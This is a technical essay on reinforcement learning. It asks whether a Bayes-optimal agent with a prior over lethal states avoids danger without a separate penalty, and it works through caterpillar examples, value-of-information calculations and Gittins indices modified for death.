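# Does Bayes-optimal exploration produce caution without a separate danger term?

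## Exploration, danger and the question to be answered

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by acting. The agent (a program, a robot or, in some models, an animal) takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. An agent new to its surroundings has to find out what they contain, and it can learn about many places only by going there. Researchers call this exploration. Some of the places may be dangerous, and a few may be fatal.

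Engineers have often dealt with the danger of exploration by giving the agent a penalty, a constraint or a fear signal. A simpler possibility is that an agent that gives an unvisited place some probability of being lethal might stay away, or look first, merely because it is maximising expected reward. The question here is how far that reasoning goes. Shen and colleagues, in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, observe that research on novelty in reinforcement learning has mostly dealt with attraction to the new, while fewer computational studies have dealt with avoidance. Animals have to manage both attraction and avoidance. Exploring a new environment teaches an animal where to feed and shelter, but *The Glass is Half-Full* also lists the drawbacks, which are more exposure to predators, less vigilance, energy spent and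 meals missed.

### An agent in a known world

Theorists usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

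*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 at every step. Walking to a nearby bush carries a penalty of 5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten the bush is better than the weed. The caterpillar must decide whether to walk to the bush and find out.

To compare the options it needs a way of adding up rewards over time. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each successive reward shrunk by one more factor of γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1:

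G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T expects to last on the order of T steps. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. It is also the sum of all the weights in the formula, so a steady reward of r per step is worth r/(1 − γ) in total. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, but about 37% of the weight lies beyond the hundredth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. For γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 1%, this is 459 steps.

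The horizon alone can determine whether the agent explores. Suppose each meal at a good bush gives a reward of 42, an empty bush gives nothing, and walking back subtracts another 5. With γ = 0.99, staying on the weed is worth 2,100 and going to look at the bush is worth about 2,240. With the same rewards and γ = 0.9, staying is worth 210 and going is worth only about 167. The preference switches near γ = 0.97, an effective horizon of about 33 steps.

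Discounting already implies a kind of danger. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that if the process ends at a known constant rate λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which equals γ^t when γ = e^(−λ). This danger is the same wherever the caterpillar goes, so it shortens the horizon but cannot represent the bush as riskier than the weed. The harder case is a danger that differs from place to place and whose size the agent does not know.

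### An agent that does not know its world

A prior is the agent's probabilities over possible worlds before seeing evidence. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after seeing the evidence. The caterpillar's prior is 90% for a world with an empty bush and 10% for a world with a rich one, and the caterpillar can learn which world it is in from a single bite.

Evidence usually comes more slowly. Suppose a spot yields food with an unknown probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. After w successes and l failures, the chance of food on the next visit is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), a standard result that Murphy uses for choices between slot machines. The chance starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/5 if the first three visits fail.

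Every step the caterpillar spends on the bush is a meal it misses on the weed. This is the conflict between exploitation, using what one knows, and exploration, learning more in the hope of doing better later. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, see the handling of this conflict as a major advantage of the Bayesian approach. The posterior contains everything the agent knows, within the model it has adopted, so the agent can choose the action that maximises expected gain given that knowledge. An agent is Bayes-optimal when it maximises expected return under its prior, taking into account the effect of its own future learning. The Bayes-adaptive MDP formalises this by making the agent's beliefs part of the state. The 2,240 above is a Bayes-optimal expected return, so it accounts for the possibility that the caterpillar finds the bush empty, walks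 home and never goes back.

That value depends on the caterpillar surviving to walk home, which it won't do if the bush is poisonous instead of empty. An agent in a lethal state can't leave it and receives no further reward. This is the extreme case of a trap, which is any state from which the agent cannot recover its earlier prospects. The hazard of a place is the probability of a lethal outcome on one visit or one time step, and a hazard prior is the agent's initial probability distribution over the hazard of something unfamiliar. With γ = 0.99, a trip to an empty bush leaves the caterpillar about 72 units worse off than if it had stayed, while a trip to a poisonous one leaves it 2,105 units worse off, which is the entire future value of the weed plus the penalty for the walk.

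The loss is that large because the agent receives a reward of 21 for each step it is alive and nothing once it is dead. If the reward for each step alive were negative, entering the same lethal state would increase the agent's total reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version of this point, using a model in which breaking a safety limit can stop the process. Adding a constant to every reward in that model adds exactly one new term to the objective, proportional to the probability of survival. So how strongly an expected-value agent avoids death depends partly on where its designer set the zero of the reward scale.

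Lethal hazards are also hard to learn about because an agent can't use what it learns from its own death. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) describe the need to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them as a fundamental obstacle. They cite the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action has unbounded benefit, the other has unbounded harm, and the agent can only guess which is which. The agent needs some further assumption from outside the data, which for a Bayesian agent is the prior.

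### Optimism bonuses and danger terms

An optimism bonus is extra reward or value that a designer gives to rarely visited states to make an agent explore. A common form adds c/√N to the estimated reward of an action that the agent has tried N times, where c is a constant, so the bonus shrinks as N grows. The agent then picks the action with the highest total.

A danger term works in the opposite direction. It is a penalty, constraint or signal for danger that a designer or evolution has added to the objective, beyond ordinary rewards and beliefs. It takes several forms, which serve different purposes.

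One form of danger term is a learned fear penalty. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) trained a second neural network to predict the probability that a state leads to catastrophe within a set number of steps. They multiplied that probability by a "fear factor" and subtracted the product from the main network's training target. The penalty was meant to counter forgetting. Once a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action) has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the training data, and the policy can drift back towards it. A large negative reward does not prevent this, because it drops out along with the examples. The fear penalty offers little protection on a first encounter, since the fear network learns which states are dangerous from catastrophes that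 have already happened.

A safety constraint leaves the reward unchanged and adds a second signal, called a cost. The agent must maximise expected return while keeping expected total cost under a set limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) places this formulation at the foundation of the field, and new algorithms such as *SGPC* (2026) still start from it. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a cost and how much of it to allow.

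Animals have innate avoidance reactions. Rodents freeze or run for shelter, without prior experience, when a dark disk expands overhead as an approaching bird of prey would. The advantage, according to *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, is that the response works the first time. Learning can still change it. *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* distinguishes such rapid, reflex-like reactions from learned fear, which requires a slower assessment of risk.

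### What counts as caution

An agent may avoid something new for many reasons. From here on, "caution" means declining or inspecting an option because its bad outcome is irreversible, when the agent would accept the same odds of a reversible bad outcome.

We can use this definition to test an agent by offering it two bushes that give the same reward when good and are equally likely to be bad. One is empty when bad, and the other is poisonous. The agent is cautious if it goes to the possibly empty bush but declines the possibly poisonous one or inspects it first. If it stays on the weed in both cases, the test doesn't show whether it is cautious.

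Impatience fails this test. The caterpillar with γ = 0.9 stays at home even when the bush is harmless, because the benefit would arrive too late to count for much. Lidayan and colleagues note that in their own example, too, immediate reward dominates when γ is small enough, and the Bayes-optimal caterpillar keeps eating. This would look like prudence to an observer who knew only that the bush might be poisonous.

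Skipping a bush merely because its expected reward is low isn't caution either. If one bush in a hundred were rich instead of one in ten, even the patient caterpillar would skip a harmless bush. A Bayes-optimal agent also declines a poisonous bush because of its expected return, since it has no other grounds for declining. That refusal is cautious because the expected return is low only on account of the future the agent would lose. The odds and the meals were good enough to justify a trip to the harmless bush.

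Dislike of variance is harder to rule out, because an agent that has it can pass the test. Poison widens the spread of possible returns as well as lowering their average, so such an agent might accept the harmless gamble and refuse the lethal one because of the spread rather than the average. Designers do build agents like this. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists limits on the variance of future reward, and explicit penalties for risk, among the established approaches to safe exploration. The test is therefore informative only for a risk-neutral agent, which cares about expected return and not spread. Shen and colleagues' model of how mice approach an unfamiliar object likewise uses separate parameters for the hazard prior and the aversion to bad outcomes.

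### Three claims

Liaw and Plaut find two main ways of modelling safe exploration. Some researchers impose a constraint in addition to reward. Others make reward the sole objective and represent disaster as a hugely negative reward or an inescapable trap, since an agent that meets either cannot score well. The question of whether caution needs a danger term is therefore whether reward and a prior over where the traps are can replace the constraint. This question involves three claims, and some could be true while others are false.

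The first claim is that a Bayes-optimal agent with a hazard prior is cautious. Since the agent is risk-neutral and its objective contains no danger term, any caution it shows in the two-bush test must come from its beliefs and planning. The claim would matter much less if it held only for a narrow range of horizons, reward scales or priors.

The second is that optimism bonuses approximate Bayes-optimal exploration but lose this caution. One reason to suspect this, from Liaw and Plaut, is that optimism in effect assumes that later gains can make up for early mistakes. Another is that a bonus of c/√N depends only on the number of visits, so an untried bush gets the same bonus whether the worst it can offer is bare twigs or poison. But the bonus is only one part of the agent's calculation, and the estimate it is added to might still reflect the hazard.

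The third and most ambitious claim is that the right prior makes a danger term unnecessary. Lidayan and colleagues offer an argument for it. They interpret many penalties, such as those for bending a robot's joints too far, as corrections for initial value estimates that are too optimistic about risky states. An agent that began with the right estimates would not need these corrections. They explain that designers still use such extra rewards and penalties because it can be difficult to program prior knowledge into a deep network before it starts learning. The third claim therefore depends largely on where an animal or a program could get the right prior and on what happens when the prior is wrong.

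## How a Bayes-adaptive agent values an unvisited state

A prior can replace a danger term only if planning turns beliefs about danger into caution. That depends on how a Bayes-optimal agent values a state it has never visited, which we can calculate by hand in small cases.

### Turning an unknown world into a known one

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), the agent's beliefs are part of its state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) pairs the physical state s with the history h, a record of what the agent has done and seen. The history affects the plan only through the posterior it produces, so other researchers pair s with that posterior, called the belief b. Many papers call such a pair a hyper-state. A caterpillar that has never left the weed and one that has come back to it from a bare bush are in the same physical state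 but in different hyper-states, and they may have good reason to act differently.

An action's expected reward is its average reward across the possible worlds, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each world is. In Lidayan and colleagues' version of the caterpillar problem, a rich bush gives a reward of 150 per meal, so a caterpillar that thinks a bush has a 10% chance of being rich expects 15 from its first meal there. The probability of each next state is averaged in the same way. Once the agent has seen what happens, Bayes' rule fully determines its new belief.

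In a world with few states, the agent can store its belief as a table of counts. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes this version, with one count for every combination of state, action and next state. Each observation adds one to the matching count, and the predicted probability of a next state is its share of the counts for that state and action. The starting counts encode the prior. For example, an agent that starts with a count of nine for "enter and survive" and one for "enter and die" predicts a 1/10 chance of dying on its first visit. After ten safe visits, it predicts a 1/20 chance.

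With these pieces we can write the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a hyper-state through the values of the hyper-states that can follow it:

V\*(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, b, a) + γ Σ P(s′, r | s, b, a) V\*(s′, b′) ]

Here R(s, b, a) is the expected reward of action a, the sum runs over every next state s′ and reward r that the agent might observe, and b′ is the belief it would hold after observing them. The best action is the one that achieves the maximum.

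The agent knows every term in this equation. The caterpillar doesn't know whether the bush is bare, but it knows that a bite there will put it in the hyper-state "at the bush, knowing it is bare" with probability 0.9. The equation treats uncertainty about the world as ordinary randomness in the transitions. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that the next hyper-state depends only on the current one and the action, so the Markov property holds and the standard theory of MDPs applies.

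The agent takes account of learning because V\* depends on the belief b′. When the agent evaluates an action, it already allows for the different choices it would make after each possible observation. Lidayan and colleagues describe this as having to "plan through its own learning". *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) likewise treats explicitly accounting for future changes in belief as necessary for acting optimally. Duff (2002) notes in *Optimal learning* that the number of hyper-states grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so practical planners have to approximate.

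The idea is older than reinforcement learning as a field. Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, described a state "compounded" of a physical point and an "information pattern". In their example, a controlled system receives a random push with an unknown probability. If the prior over that probability is fixed, the number of steps with a push and the number without capture everything the controller has learned. Edward Silver (1963) applied Bayesian methods to Markov decisions in his Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Martin (1967) covered the subject at book length in *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*, which also began as an MIT thesis. Duff's dissertation later used simulation and function approximation from reinforcement learning to find approximate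 solutions.

### The caterpillar's calculation

Lidayan and colleagues use a discount factor of γ = 0.95 in their example. A caterpillar that stays on the weed gets a reward of 21 per step, for a return of 21/0.05 = 420. If it goes to the bush, it loses 5 for the walk and takes a bite. One time in ten the bush is rich, and the caterpillar stays there for a return of 3,000. Nine times in ten it gets nothing from the bite, loses 5 walking back and eats weed from then on, for a return of about 374. The expected return on reaching the bush is therefore 637. Discounting this by one step and subtracting 5 for the walk gives 600, which is more than 420, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar goes to the bush.

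A planner that ignores its own future learning, which Lidayan and colleagues call certainty-equivalent, reaches the opposite decision. At each step it picks the fixed policy with the best average return under its current beliefs. Going to the bush and staying there returns 280 on average, because nine times in ten the bush is bare and the caterpillar stays on it forever. Staying on the weed returns 420, so the caterpillar never checks the bush, even though its prior is correct.

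To separate what an agent gains from knowing things from what it gains from being in a good place, Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a hyper-state into two parts. With h₀ for the initial history, before the agent has learned anything, the parts are:

Value of information: V_I(s, h) = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

Value of opportunity: V_O(s, h) = V\*(s, h₀)

The value of information and the value of opportunity add up to V\*(s, h) by construction. Watching television may add detail to the history, but its value of information is zero if none of that detail helps the agent earn more. Searching an empty wing of a maze has a positive value of information, because the agent can then confine its search to the rest. The value of opportunity is low beside an icy cliff where injury is always likely and high next to a known goal. Lidayan and colleagues use this split to classify exploration bonuses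 and penalties according to the value each one stands in for.

This value of information is calculated for a single history, so bad news can make it negative. A caterpillar that is at the bush but has learned nothing yet has a value of 637. Finding the bush rich raises this to 3,000, a value of information of about +2,363. Finding it bare lowers it to 394, a value of information of about −243. The probability-weighted average of the two is about +18. It is small because the 637 already includes the expected benefit of what the caterpillar will learn from its first bite.

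The same scheme covers lethal states. A dead agent's value is zero whatever its history, so both parts are zero, even if the fatal step revealed a lot about the bush.

### A known option and a new one

A simpler problem shows how much this matters. Suppose a known option gives a reward of 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99, staying with it forever is worth 100. With probability 1 − p, a new option is good and gives 1.2 on every step, which is worth 120. With probability p, it is bad and always gives 0. Trying it once reveals which.

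If "bad" means empty, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to the known option, for a return of 0.99 × 100 = 99. Trying is better than staying when

(1 − p) × 120 + p × 99 > 100

Subtracting 100 from both sides and dividing by the effective horizon of 100 steps gives (1 − p)(0.2) > p(0.01). The agent therefore tries the new option for any p up to about 0.952, which is odds of nearly twenty to one against success, because it would benefit from a success for the rest of its life and lose only one meal from a failure.

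If "bad" means death, the return after a bad draw is 0 instead of 99. The agent then tries the new option only when (1 − p) × 120 > 100, that is, when p is below about 0.167.

These are the two bushes of the earlier test. For every p between about 0.167 and 0.952, the agent takes the gamble when the bad outcome is emptiness and refuses it when the bad outcome is death. It therefore passes the test for caution without a danger term in its objective. Shen and colleagues explain that an action with uncertain effects is usually worth something extra in a BAMDP because the agent can repeat or abandon it, depending on what it finds. The same freedom underlies the Gittins index. An agent that finds an option empty after one try can still switch to another, which it can't do if the option kills it.

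The agent tries a possibly empty option when p is below 0.2/(1.2 − γ), a threshold that rises with the agent's patience, γ. For a possibly lethal option, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.17, regardless of γ.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Highest acceptable p if bad means empty | Highest acceptable p if bad means death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.167 |
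| 0.9 | 10 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.952 | 0.167 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.167 |

A longer horizon increases the possible gain from trying an option. If the agent loses only one meal when the option fails, the gain soon outweighs the loss. If failure kills the agent, a longer horizon increases the loss by exactly the same factor as the gain, so the horizon cancels out. A more patient agent is therefore more willing to try harmless novelties, but not potentially lethal ones. The gap between the last two columns is the range of p in which the agent is cautious, and it widens from zero at γ = 0 to more than four-fifths of all possible values as γ increases.

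The exact cancellation depends on details of the example. Here one visit resolves the agent's uncertainty, and an agent that survives it is safe from then on. Suppose instead that the new option always pays 1.2 but carries a known hazard on every visit. The highest acceptable hazard per visit is then about 2% at γ = 0.9 and 0.2% at γ = 0.99, so a patient agent is more cautious. A delay before reaching the new option makes a patient agent less cautious than an impatient one. If the agent must walk ten steps without food to get there, an agent with γ = 0.9 won't go at any p, while one with γ = 0.99 will go up to p of about 0.079. As γ approaches 1, this threshold rises toward one in six but never exceeds it.

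One in six is still a high chance of death to accept for a 20% rise in reward. The limit depends only on the ratio of the two rewards. An agent offered twice its present reward would accept any chance of death below one half, and at ten times its present reward it would accept any chance below nine in ten. An agent can therefore pass the test for caution and still take risks that most people would think reckless.

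### Looking before entering

Let p be 0.2, just above the lethal threshold. Entering is worth 0.8 × 120 = 96 and staying is worth 100, so the agent stays away. Suppose it could first find out, from a safe distance and without losing any reward, whether the new option is lethal. Four times in five it would learn that the option is good and collect 120. Otherwise it would stay and collect 100. The average is 116, compared with 100 without the information, so the information is worth 16 units.

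These 16 units are a value of information in the older sense of decision theory, the agent's gain over deciding without the information, averaged over everything it might find out. They are also all that the agent loses, on average, by not knowing the true world. Guez and colleagues observe that a Bayes-optimal agent can't expect to do better than one that already knows the true world, and here the informed agent averages 116.

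If inspection takes one step without food, it is worth 0.99 × 116, or about 115, and the agent still prefers it to staying put. The agent would go without food for up to 14 steps to inspect, but with γ = 0.9 the limit is one step. In this example, a more patient agent will spend longer examining the risk of death, but it won't accept a higher one.

If a one-step look is available, the agent enters without looking only when p is below about 0.012. It looks first when p is between about 0.012 and 0.949, and ignores the new option when p is higher. That upper limit is almost the same as the 0.952 limit for a harmless option. A quick, reliable inspection makes the lethal problem much like the reversible one, because the agent can again find out that an option is bad and lose only a meal.

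Free, perfect information is worth most at the lethal threshold, about 16.7 units. Below the threshold it is worth 100p, because it prevents deaths the agent would otherwise have risked. Above the threshold it is worth 20(1 − p), because it lets the agent take good options it would otherwise have refused. Information is therefore worth little to an agent that is almost certain either way.

Real inspections sometimes miss dangers. Suppose an inspection reveals a lethal option with probability q and never raises a false alarm. At p = 0.2, the inspection is worth 20q − 4 units if q is above 0.2, which comes to 12 units at q = 0.8. If q is 0.2 or less, it is worth nothing, because the chance of death is still at least one in six after an inspection that finds no danger, and the agent would stay away whatever it saw.

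The same calculation makes the agent keep away from the new option and willing to go hungry to study it, so it has no separate drive for avoidance or curiosity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says more generally that Bayesian agents with sufficiently broad priors seek information when they expect it to improve their future rewards. The paper also warns that adding random exploration to guarantee that the agent eventually behaves optimally can incapacitate it. The guarantee then still holds, but only because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

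### What the result depends on

These calculations assume that the prior gives some probability to the state being lethal, that death is worth less than living, and that the agent plans more than one step ahead and accounts for what it will learn.

Suppose the prior rules out lethality. The agent then believes that the option has a 0.2 probability of being bad and that a bad option is merely empty, when in fact a bad option is lethal. It expects a return of 115.8 from entering, so it enters. Its true expected return is 96, which is less than it would get by staying home. Learning can't correct the error in time, because the only observation that would expose it is the agent's own death. Bayes' rule also keeps the probability of a lethal world at zero whatever the agent observes, because it multiplies each world's prior probability by how well that world predicts the evidence.

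A prior that makes danger too improbable can fail in the same way. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a choice between slot-machine arms in which the arm that pays more often may be a trap. In a risky world, that arm sometimes yields −1,000, a very large loss that does not end the game. When the agent correctly gave the risky world a probability of 99%, maximising expected value was enough to favour the conservative arm. Another agent in the experiments put that probability at 1%. For that agent, the trap's expected loss is 99 times smaller, so it has less reason to choose the conservative arm.

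The premise about death matters because the agent's choice depends on D, its return after a bad draw. For any D under 100, the agent tries the new option whenever p is below 20/(120 − D). This threshold is 0.167 for death, where D = 0, and 0.952 for an empty option, where D = 99. Many training simulators restart an agent after it "dies". If the restart comes one step later and the agent keeps what it has learned, D is 99 again, and a Bayes-optimal agent treats death like an empty option. The 0.167 threshold therefore applies only when death is permanent. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) draws this distinction between the end of a training episode and a terminal state that no outside reset can undo.

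The zero of the reward scale matters here too. If the designer lowers the reward for every step of life by 2 and leaves death at zero, the known option is worth −100 and a good new option −80, so entering is worth −80(1 − p). The agent enters at every p, and it values the new option more when that option is more likely to kill it. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports the same fault in a simulation. Its agent needs energy to survive and acts to keep a running cost low. With the cost of death set to zero, the agent ranked a nearly dead state above a fully fed one over part of the range of settings, and behaved both randomly and self-destructively. With the cost set to 100, it survived and still explored. Choosing how large a value to assign to death is a separate problem, which also matters for risk aversion.

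The last premise concerns planning. The first row of the table shows an agent that considers only the next reward, and its threshold is 0.167 in both columns. It avoids the lethal option as often as the patient agent does, but it avoids the empty option just as often, so its avoidance isn't caution. With a different prize, it accepts a risk of death that the patient agent refuses. Suppose the new option offers a single meal worth 5, after which the agent returns to its usual food, and there is a 10% chance that the meal is fatal. The short-sighted agent compares 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 with 1 and eats. An agent with γ = 0.99 compares 0.9 × (5 + 99) = 93.6 with 100 and refuses, although it would eat if the worst outcome were getting no meal.

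A long horizon is not enough either if the agent plans as though its beliefs were fixed. The certainty-equivalent planner compares 100 for staying with (1 − p) × 120 for committing to the new option forever. The comparison is the same whether "bad" means empty or lethal, because an agent that stays at an empty option forever earns no more than a dead one. Its threshold is therefore 0.167 in both cases, however long its horizon. It also has no reason to inspect the option first, since inspection uses a step and, in its plan, changes nothing afterwards. Lidayan and colleagues model many common learning algorithms, including Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, as planners of this type. If such an algorithm avoids a lethal place, we can't conclude that it does so because the place is irreversible.

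*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) proves that the resulting avoidance can be permanent. The agent in its example can stay on a safe option that gives a reward of c per step, or make a probe that reveals whether another option is better or worthless. The agent holds its beliefs fixed while it plans, and it evaluates each action by a low quantile of the possible returns instead of the average. It updates its beliefs after every real step, but the safe option produces the same observation in both cases, so its beliefs never change and it never probes. With c = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, it collects a return of 80 when the other option is better, while probing and then switching would have collected 98. A Bayes-optimal agent would probe if it assigned a probability of more than about 4% to the other option being better.

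## Gittins indices with harmless and with lethal options

We can compare one new option with one known option by hand. But a forager or a program often faces many unfamiliar options at once, and the number of hyper-states then grows too fast for direct calculation. For one family of problems, we can use Gittins indices to value each option separately. We can also use them to explain in general terms why an agent gains from trying harmless new options, and to show which step of that explanation fails when an option can kill.

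### The bandit problem and its solution

In a bandit problem, an agent has several options and uses one at each step. Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, gives each option its own state. Using an option produces a reward and may change that option's state. In the Bayesian version, the state is the agent's belief about the option, such as a count of the meals and failures at a feeding spot. The agent aims to maximize its expected discounted return.

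Ten options with 100 possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states. In the early 1970s, John Gittins and David Jones found that an agent doesn't need to consider the joint states. It needs only one number, called the Gittins index, for each state of each option, or a thousand numbers in all. It acts optimally if it always uses the option whose current index is highest. The result surprised people. Weber repeats the statistician Peter Whittle's story of an eminent colleague who was asked how he would respond to news that the bandit problem had been solved, and who replied that it wasn't the sort of problem that could be solved.

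The theorem requires the options to be independent, so that using one reveals nothing about the others. Each option must also stay unchanged while the agent uses another, and discounting must be geometric, with the same factor γ at every step.

To compute the index of an option in state x, imagine that the agent uses only this option and may stop whenever it likes. A stopping rule τ tells it when to stop, given what it has seen so far. The index is the best achievable ratio of discounted reward to discounted time:

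Index(x) = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, describe the Gittins index as the largest discounted average reward the agent can achieve by choosing when to stop. The agent must use the option at least once. Singla (2022), in *Gittins' Index Theorem*, gives an example with γ = 1/2 in which an option pays 1, 10, 1, 1 and then nothing. The discounted average is 1 if the agent stops after one use, (1 + 5)/(1 + 0.5) = 4 after two, and about 3.6 after three. The index is therefore 4, although the next reward is only 1.

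We can also read the index as a retirement payment. Suppose the agent can give up the option for good and receive a fixed payment m for every remaining step. If m is large, it retires at once, and if m is small, it carries on, at least for a while. The index is the m at which the agent is indifferent between retiring and continuing, so it values an uncertain option by the certain payment the agent would accept in exchange. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) calls this payment the "equitable surrender value".

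Singla's proof of the theorem uses a similar device. The agent pays a charge each time it uses an option, initially equal to the option's index, so it can break even but can't make a profit on average. Whenever the index drops below the charge, the charge falls to the new index, which leaves the agent just willing to continue. No policy can then earn more, on average, than the charges it pays. The charge on each option never rises, so an agent that always uses the option with the highest index pays the large charges first, when discounting has reduced them least. It also breaks even, because it never abandons an option whose index is above its charge. Its expected reward therefore equals the largest total of charges that any policy could pay.

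### Why harmless uncertainty adds value

One of the stopping rules in the definition is to use the option once and stop. The ratio for that rule is the expected immediate reward. The index is the maximum over all rules, so it is at least as high as that reward. The exploration premium, which is the index minus the expected immediate reward, is therefore never negative in a standard bandit.

The premium comes from the agent's freedom to repeat or abandon an option. For the feeding spot whose chance of yielding food is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expected reward of the first visit is 0.5. With γ = 0.9, an agent that returns until its first failure gets a ratio of 0.677. The best rule tolerates a failure after a long enough run of successes, and published tables put the index at about 0.703. A Bayes-optimal agent would leave a spot known to yield food on 70% of visits to try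 one that it expects to yield food on 50%. The index has no simple formula. Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index* that researchers approximate it because the beliefs can take infinitely many values and the process has no natural end.

The same freedom can make a long shot the better first choice. Scully and Terenin describe an agent that has found a prize worth 10 and can open two more boxes, at a cost of 1 each, but can keep only one prize. The first box contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. On its own, the first box is worth 6 after the opening cost and the second only 2.6. Their Gittins indices are 12 and 13, respectively, and the agent does slightly better by opening the second box first, averaging 11.4 instead of 11.3. An empty box costs the agent 1 and leaves it with the prize of 10.

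### Adding death to the index

A lethal option removes the freedom to go back. We can find the new index from the retirement payment. Retiring now is worth m/(1 − γ). If the agent uses the option until τ and then retires, it gets the rewards from the option, followed by the retirement payments if it is still alive to receive them. Let A be 1 if it is alive at τ and 0 if it is dead, and let all rewards after death be zero. The agent is indifferent when

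m/(1 − γ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] + E[γ^τ A] · m/(1 − γ)

Solving for m and taking the best stopping rule gives the index with death:

Index(x) = max over τ of (1 − γ) E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / (1 − E[γ^τ A])

If the agent always survives, the denominator equals (1 − γ) times the discounted time, and the index reduces to the ordinary one. If the agent survives each visit with probability σ, then E[γ^τ A] is (γσ)^τ for a fixed number of visits τ, so the survival probability acts as an extra discount factor specific to that option. At γ = 0.99, an option that kills the agent on 1% of visits has a combined discount factor of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

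Both formulas apply to the earlier example, in which the known option pays 1 and the new one pays 1.2 if it is good, with γ = 0.99 and a probability p that it is bad. The best rule is to try the new option once and stay if it is good. If a bad option merely pays nothing, the index is 1.2(1 − p)/(1 − 0.99p), which is about 1.197 at p = 0.2. If a bad option is lethal, then at τ the agent is either dead or has stayed forever, so the denominator is 1 and the index is 1.2(1 − p), or 0.96 at p = 0.2. The known option has an index of 1, so the agent tries the new option in the first case and declines it in the second, as before. Setting each index equal to 1 gives the earlier thresholds of 0.952 and 0.167.

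| Probability p that the new option is bad | Expected immediate reward | Index if bad means empty | Index if bad means death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.199 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.197 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.188 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.101 | 0.12 |

The harmless index hardly falls until the option is almost certainly bad. In the lethal case the premium is zero at every p.

In the correct formula, a fatal visit uses up all the time the agent had left, which is 100 discounted steps here, so at p = 0.2 the ratio is 96/100. It is easy to count only the time during which the agent is alive. Someone who has heard that survival is a kind of discounting might multiply both the rewards and the time by the probability of being alive before dividing. That gives 96/80.2, or 1.197 again, and the agent chooses the lethal option.

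The lower limit on the index, which comes from using the option once and then retiring, also changes. It is now (1 − γ)/(1 − γσ) times the expected immediate reward. This is less than the immediate reward whenever σ is below 1, so the premium can be negative. For example, an option that always pays 1.2 but kills on 1% of visits has an index of 0.012/0.0199, or about 0.60. That is half its immediate reward, and a known option that safely pays 0.61 is better.

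### Gold mines and generalised bandits

Richard Bellman's gold-mining problem, which is two decades older than Gittins's theorem, has the same structure. *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations* (Bellman and Lehman, 1953) solves a version with two mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one machine. On each dig the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left in the mine or breaks beyond repair and extracts nothing. The owner wants to mine as much gold as possible, on average, before the machine breaks.

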